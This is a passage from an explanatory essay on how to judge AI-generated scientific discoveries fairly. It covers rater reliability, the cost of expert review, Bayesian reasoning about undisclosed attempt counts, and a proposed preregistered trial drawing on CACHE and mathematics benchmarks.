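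Blinding reviewers to an idea's source doesn't always work, because in a small field a specialist will often recognise whose work it comes from. Blinding also doesn't correct for beliefs that the whole field shares, since a reviewer who thinks a mechanism is impossible will reject it whoever proposes it.

Several raters who work independently can reduce the noise in individual opinions. If two raters' scores correlate at r, statisticians estimate the reliability of an average of k raters with the Spearman–Brown formula:

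reliability = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

If raters' scores correlate at 0.57, as in *InsightPro*, the average of three raters has a reliability of 0.80, and the average of five has 0.87. That is worth the few hours it takes. But the safety researchers' 53 percent agreement before discussion corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.1, which would require 36 raters to reach 0.80. For close decisions between decent ideas, running a small experiment may take less work than collecting enough ratings.

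The formula measures only whether another panel would give similar scores. If all the raters share the same mistaken belief, a larger panel will express it more consistently, so it makes sense to include someone from a neighbouring field and to record the spread of scores as well as the average. An idea that gets two 5s and two 1s may be more worth testing than one that gets four 3s.

The recordings that Baig and colleagues analysed suggest that closer reading, clearer writing or a literature search could have resolved 32 percent of the disagreements. In 17 percent of cases one researcher had misread the proposal, in 6 percent both found the text confusing, and in the rest of the 32 percent somebody was unaware of earlier work. Another 23 percent came from different expectations about facts, such as how widely a technique would work, which an experiment could in principle settle. In 21 percent,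 the researchers valued importance, novelty and ease differently, and evidence would not have made them agree.

That is the argument for requiring a reason with every rejection. Different reasons call for different responses, and some are easy to check:

| Reason for rejection | What the proposer can do |
|---|---|
| Somebody has already found this | Ask for the paper or a dated record |
| We tried it and it failed | Ask for the dose, the conditions and the number of attempts |
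| The data can't show this | Test the method on simulated data where the answer is known |
| It contradicts an established result | Ask which result, and check how well others have confirmed it |
| It isn't important | Ask experts with different priorities |

A "no" without a reason could mean any of these. A written reason also lets people learn from mistakes, because they can check years later which kinds of objection turned out to be right. A sentence and a reference would usually be enough.

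### Who pays for the experts?

All of this takes time, and experts have little to spare. The timetable for the safety study implies about 90 hours of researchers' work, or 40 minutes for each of the 135 proposals, and Baig and colleagues paid professional rates for it. At that pace, one person would need more than 30 years of full-time work to judge 100,000 candidates. Carrying out ideas takes far longer than judging them. The 43 projects in Si's second study took over 4,300 hours in total.

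Generating ideas costs far less than having experts judge them. The analogy method that Shen's team developed costs about two cents per problem. If an expert's time is worth $100 an hour, 40 minutes costs around $67, more than 3,000 times as much. Whoever runs the agents therefore saves money by sending out every idea and leaving other people to find the good ones.

Peer review makes this worse, because journals and conferences mostly rely on unpaid reviewers. A developer who submits a hundred weak candidates takes up time that reviewers could have spent on somebody else's good one, and isn't charged for it. Charging the proposer for each review would give developers a reason to filter their candidates first. It would also shut out people with little money, including the occasional researcher like Swanson, unless funders covered their fees or reviewers refunded them when a candidate proved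 worth reading.

Payment also creates a conflict of interest when the developer chooses the experts. Reviewers who hope for more work may be reluctant to say that everything on the list is old or wrong. A university, funder or scientific society could instead hold the money, choose the reviewers and pay them the same amount whatever they conclude.

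## What would a fair test of the method look like?

A funder deciding whether to pay for a search by AI agents needs to know how often the candidates from such searches hold up. The public usually hears about a single success. How much that success should raise confidence in the method depends on how many other candidates failed, and developers often don't report that number.

### What one success is worth

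Bayes' rule gives the size of the change. In its odds form:

odds after the evidence = odds before × (chance of the evidence if the claim is true / chance of the evidence if it is false)

Suppose a funder thinks a new system is either good, with a hit rate of 5 percent, or poor, with a hit rate of 1 in 1,000. The funder thinks there is a 10 percent chance that it is good, so the odds are 1 to 9. If the developer tests one candidate and it succeeds, that success is 0.05 / 0.001 = 50 times as likely from a good system as from a poor one. The odds become 50 to 9, or about an 85 percent chance that the system is good.

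Now suppose the developer tried 1,000 candidates and announced a success. A good system would almost certainly have produced at least one. A poor system whose candidates each had a 1-in-1,000 chance of success would have done so about 63 percent of the time (1 − 0.999^1000). The announcement therefore raises the odds that the system is good by a factor of only 1.6.

| Candidates tried | Chance that a good system has a success | Chance that a poor system has one | Probability that the system is good, after the announcement |
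|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.1% | 85% |
| 100 | 99% | 9.5% | 54% |
| 1,000 | nearly 100% | 63% | 15% |
| 10,000 | nearly 100% | nearly 100% | 10% |

The press release could be the same in all four cases, so a reader who doesn't know the number of attempts can't tell whether it should nearly convince them or not change their view at all.

### Missing denominators

By the summer of 2026, selective reporting of AI results was a common complaint in mathematics. Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the age of AI*, writes that "successes are announced and failures are not", and that developers often don't disclose the number of attempts, the computing cost or the amount of human help. Adamczewski and Bloom use the phrase "a numerator without a denominator" for announcements that report successes without the number of attempts.

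On 1 August 2026, OpenAI released solutions to ten major problems and put the cost of each at less than $2,000. Willison (2026) noticed that OpenAI had not disclosed how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without solving them. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, quotes OpenAI's Noam Brown as confirming that "we did try other major problems without success", but Brown gave no number. A system that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts would need about 10,000 attempts to produce ten solutions. At $2,000 each, those attempts would cost about $20 million, which a large AI company could afford, so the cost alone didn't rule out a very low success rate.

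In October, OpenAI did disclose how many problems its model had been given. The total was about 4,000, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), and the papers fell into 372 groups of results, a rate of about 9 percent. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, point out that an earlier announcement had put the rate at 45 percent, and that OpenAI counted only 63 percent of the 372 as full solutions, which lowers the rate to about 6 percent. That is still extraordinary for hard problems and far above 1 in 1,000, and it is easier to believe because OpenAI disclosed the failures.

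The success rate also depends on which results count as successes. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) describes a project that screened 700 Erdős problems labelled "open" and classified 13 as addressed. For eight of the 13, the researchers had found an earlier solution in the literature, so only five seemed to be new. The rate is 1.9 percent if all 13 count and 0.7 percent if only those five do.

### Updating on a complete record

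With a complete record, a funder can estimate the hit rate. A Beta distribution describes a belief about an unknown rate by giving a weight to every value between 0 and 1. Beta(a, b) has a mean of a / (a + b). Each new success adds 1 to a, and each failure adds 1 to b.

Someone who expects a hit rate of around 5 percent, but is very unsure, might start with a Beta(1, 19) prior, which has a mean of 1/20. Suppose a developer then names 20 candidates in advance, and laboratories confirm six. The updated distribution is Beta(7, 33), with a mean of 7/40, or 17.5 percent. This is lower than the 30 percent in the trial because the prior carries as much weight as the 20 results. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 8 to 31 percent.

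If the developer had picked those six confirmations out of 200 candidates, the full record would give Beta(7, 213), with a mean of 3.2 percent, and the funder should then think less of the system than before.

The starting belief matters a good deal while the record is short. After six confirmations in 20, a person who started at 1 percent, with Beta(1, 99), would estimate the confirmation rate at about 6 percent, and a person who thought every rate equally likely, with Beta(1, 1), would estimate it at 32 percent. After 60 confirmations in 200, their estimates would be 20 and 30 percent. People who disagree about AI agents could therefore settle much of their disagreement by agreeing on a large enough trial.

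### A trial in seven steps

A trial that looks forward, unlike a backtest, could work like this:

1. Choose several fields before anybody has seen a result. The organisers list fields in which a test takes less than a year, draw five by lot, and collect questions from researchers in those fields.
2. Register every candidate. Each team submits a fixed number by a deadline, and the organisers publish a timestamped cryptographic hash of each list.
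3. Add two comparison groups. Experts answer the same questions by the same deadline, and a program draws random picks from all the plausible answers.
4. Hide the source of each candidate from the people who choose and run the tests.
5. Fix the criteria in writing. "True" might mean an effect of a stated size in two laboratories, "new" that an agreed set of searches and enquiries found nothing earlier, and "important" that a panel gave the candidate a high enough score before the tests.
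6. Have independent laboratories run the tests for a fee that doesn't depend on the outcome. A second laboratory repeats every success and a random sample of the failures.
7. Publish every result on a date set in advance, including the failures and any candidates that nobody managed to test.

The developer shouldn't choose the questions, because the success rate depends heavily on them. GPT-6 Astra solved only 3 percent of Bloom's hand-picked Erdős problems. For *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs*, Jenne, Brown and colleagues (2026) instead took 200 conjectures at random from recent papers. Three OpenAI models, used one after another, proposed answers to 125 of them. About 84 percent of the answers passed a review by the same kind of model, though no expert checked them. Many of the answers were easy to find. A model classified roughly 60 percent of the approved counterexamples from the first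 two attempts as ones that a specialist would have on a standard list of things to try. Others succeeded only because the conjecture mistakenly included a trivial case. Both rates are informative, but a developer who could choose between the two sets of questions could report whichever rate looked better.

If each candidate gets its own hash, a developer could register 1,000 candidates and reveal only the six that succeeded. Registering one hash for the whole list prevents this, as long as each developer can register only one list per question. The developer should also add some random characters to the list before hashing it. Otherwise a rival could hash likely combinations of drug names until one matched.

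The random picks show how many candidates would pass by luck. They have to be plausible, since beating absurd ones would prove little. For a question about a disease, the program could draw them at random from approved drugs that some paper connects with a process in that disease. *From Scientific Observations to Mechanisms* (2026), a benchmark of 300 tasks, includes empty hypotheses and hypotheses that don't match the task as a similar control for its scoring.

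Fixed criteria will sometimes exclude a real success. In Adamczewski and Bloom's benchmark, GPT-6 Astra disproved a conjecture that Erdős had made in 1931. But the software had calculated the run's cost using an older model's lower prices, and the true cost was $405, over the $300 limit. Adamczewski and Bloom left the result out of the score and reported it separately, as a fair test should.

If there isn't enough money to test every candidate, the organisers should test a random sample rather than the ones that look best. *Accelerating Social Science Research via Agentic Hypothesization and Experimentation* (2026) did this on a small scale, drawing ten hypotheses at random from a system's novel output for five professors to review.

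### How many candidates, and at what price?

Suppose that 5 percent of the random picks would pass and 20 percent of the agents' candidates would. To have 80 percent power to detect the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level, each group needs this many candidates:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.20 × 0.80 + 0.05 × 0.95) / (0.20 − 0.05)² ≈ 73

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power. The middle term measures how much the two hit rates would vary by chance. A stricter formula that suits small counts gives about 89 candidates in each group. With only 20 in each, the trial would miss the difference about two times in three.

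Three groups of 75 candidates, each with 15 from each of five fields, would require 225 tests. If a test in cells costs $5,000, which is only a guess, the first round would cost about $1.1 million, or around 1 percent of what the US National Science Foundation has put into automated laboratories. If each candidate needed a $50,000 animal study, the cost would be about $11 million. Clinical trials of all 225 would not be feasible.

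Such a trial could show whether agents beat chance, but probably not whether they beat experts. If 12 percent of the experts' picks and 20 percent of the agents' picks would pass, detecting the difference would take about 326 candidates in each group. The comparison between Co-Scientist and Peltz had five targets in total.

The formula also assumes that one candidate's result doesn't predict another's. Three drugs that block the same protein will tend to pass or fail together, as the BRD4 inhibitors did in the liver study. If all the candidates came in sets of three, with a correlation of 0.5 between results in the same set, the trial would need twice as many candidates. Limiting each team to one candidate per mechanism would keep the number lower.

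### Schemes that come close

Outside validation is still rare. Only one of the nine systems in Ding and colleagues' survey that run the whole research cycle by themselves had it, and that system predates agents built on language models.

In biology, the nearest thing to the proposed trial is CACHE, a series of competitions in which teams use computational methods to find molecules that might bind to a chosen protein. Conscience's *CACHE Challenge #5 reveals multiple paths to success against a hard-to-target GPCR* (2026) announced the latest results in August. CACHE reports that 24 teams named 1,455 compounds before anybody tested them, and that a committee of outside experts scored the hits without knowing which team had proposed them. Nine of the 22 entries in the results table scored zero, and CACHE published those scores with the rest.

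The competition also shows why the threshold for a hit has to be set before the test. The aim was to block a protein involved in metabolic disorders. In the first round, 147 compounds (10 percent) passed the initial screen, 44 (3 percent) did well enough for a second round, and 13 (0.9 percent) blocked the protein in cells, all of them weakly. An organiser who defined a hit afterwards could have reported any of these three rates.

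A trial must apply all its criteria to the same candidate, as an earlier round shows. *CACHE Challenge #3* (2026) reports that over 85 percent of the molecules teams proposed were chemically new, but the best confirmed hits resembled compounds that others had already published. Reporting the share of new candidates and the share of confirmed ones separately would have hidden this.

CACHE has no group of random picks, and its teams look for molecules that fit one protein, not for overlooked links in the literature. But it shows that rival teams will accept these rules. Conscience, the Canadian nonprofit that organises CACHE, estimates in its *Frequently Asked Questions* that a team spends about $50,000 per round, including two people's salaries for two months, and that most challenges take 18 to 24 months. CACHE pays for the laboratory tests.

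In mathematics, Adamczewski and Bloom's benchmark meets most of the conditions, and it shows how much counting failed attempts can raise the cost per solution. After the official run, they gave GPT-6 Astra further attempts with larger budgets and reached five solutions in total. The successful attempts cost between $47 and $1,384 each. Including the failures, the computing cost more than $220,000, or over $44,000 per solution.

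Google DeepMind's funding for independent scientists, which comes with access to Co-Scientist, meets the condition of independent testing, but the company's description mentions no advance registration, comparison group or duty to publish failures. Registration would be the easiest to add, because each scientist could deposit the system's full list of hypotheses before the first experiment. Zitnik envisages AI systems that keep a record linking each result to the hypothesis behind it, which would also make failures easy to publish.

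| Scheme | Fixed before testing | Who checks the results | Compared with | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CACHE | Target and candidates | Outside laboratories and experts | Other teams | Published |
| Adamczewski and Bloom's benchmark | Problems and budget | A proof checker | Other AI models | Published |
| OpenAI's October papers | Not stated | Partly a proof checker | Nothing | Total number only |
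| Google DeepMind's funding | Not stated | Independent scientists | Not stated | Not stated |

### Writing a forecast that somebody can settle

People who disagree about whether agents will find breakthroughs can also bet on it, or at least record their probabilities, but this works only if they can later agree on what happened. In 2025, the annual State of AI Report predicted that open-ended agents would make "a meaningful scientific discovery end-to-end" within a year. Its *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) graded that prediction "Partial" because several systems had reported discoveries but "their significance was not broadly agreed".

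The wording made that outcome likely. State of AI Report's *Can AI Agents Make Scientific Discoveries?* names independent reproduction, validation by experts, or acceptance by a serious scientific venue as the strongest evidence. A result can easily have one of these without the others, and "meaningful" has no defined threshold. The forecasters also grade their own predictions, though they publish the whole record, which State of AI Report gives as 33 hits, 13 partials and 23 misses.

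A better question names a date, a judge and a threshold:

*By 31 December 2029, will the confirmed share of AI candidates in a qualifying trial exceed the confirmed share of random picks by at least 10 percentage points?*

- A trial qualifies if its organisers register it by the end of 2027, follow the seven steps, and include at least five fields outside mathematics and at least 73 candidates per group.
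- If several trials qualify, the one registered first decides the question.
- The judges are three scientists whom a national academy appoints before testing starts. None may have received money from a developer in the trial.
- A candidate that nobody has tested by the deadline counts as unconfirmed.
- If no trial qualifies, the question is void.

The two years for testing match the time that CACHE usually needs. If the true rates are 20 and 5 percent, the agents would clear the 10-point threshold about 83 percent of the time, and if both are 5 percent, they would clear it less than 1 percent of the time. Without the rule that voids the question, "no" could mean either that the agents had failed or that nobody had paid for a trial. Whether anybody will register a trial can be a separate question.

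A forecast about a single breakthrough needs the same parts. For instance, forecasters could estimate the chance that a drug will meet the main goal of a randomised trial with at least 200 patients by the end of 2031. The trial would have to test a use that an AI system proposed and its developer registered before any test. The judges would also need an agreed way to search for earlier proposals, or the forecast could end in a dispute like the one over ripasudil.

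### Slow importance and secret attempts

One objection to any such trial is that a result's importance takes years to become clear. The best partial remedy is to start from questions whose answers would matter whoever found them. Bloom picked only problems that would merit a paper in a high-level journal if a human solved them, so he had largely established their importance before the models began. In medicine, patients and doctors could rank the questions by importance.

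This leaves out discoveries that nobody asked for. A panel in 1987 would probably have given the odd repeats in bacterial DNA a low score. The organisers could therefore report on the first date whether each result is true and new, then have a new panel score the confirmed results again after five and ten years. A funder could hold back half of any prize until the later scores are in.

A fair test may not require companies to disclose much, which would weaken the other objection, that they won't disclose their attempts. CACHE lets teams keep their code secret and remain anonymous during the competition, and afterwards it needs permission to name any team outside the top three. A company's failure can therefore count in the published total without the company being named. If outsiders can use a system, the organisers can run it themselves and count the attempts, as Adamczewski and Bloom did.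 Otherwise, an auditor could read the company's logs in confidence and publish only the number of attempts.

Companies don't have to take part in such tests, however. Anthropic donated to the second round of First Proof but did not submit a model, according to Scientific American. Readers can treat any success announced without the number of attempts as weak evidence, which gives companies with high success rates a reason to publish them.

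A company that does take part could still cheat by testing thousands of candidates beforehand and entering only the ones that worked. The organisers can make this much harder by drawing the questions after the teams have signed up and giving them a week to answer, which is too little time for most laboratory experiments. A company could still test candidates on stored data overnight, so the organisers can also check the answers on data that no team has seen.
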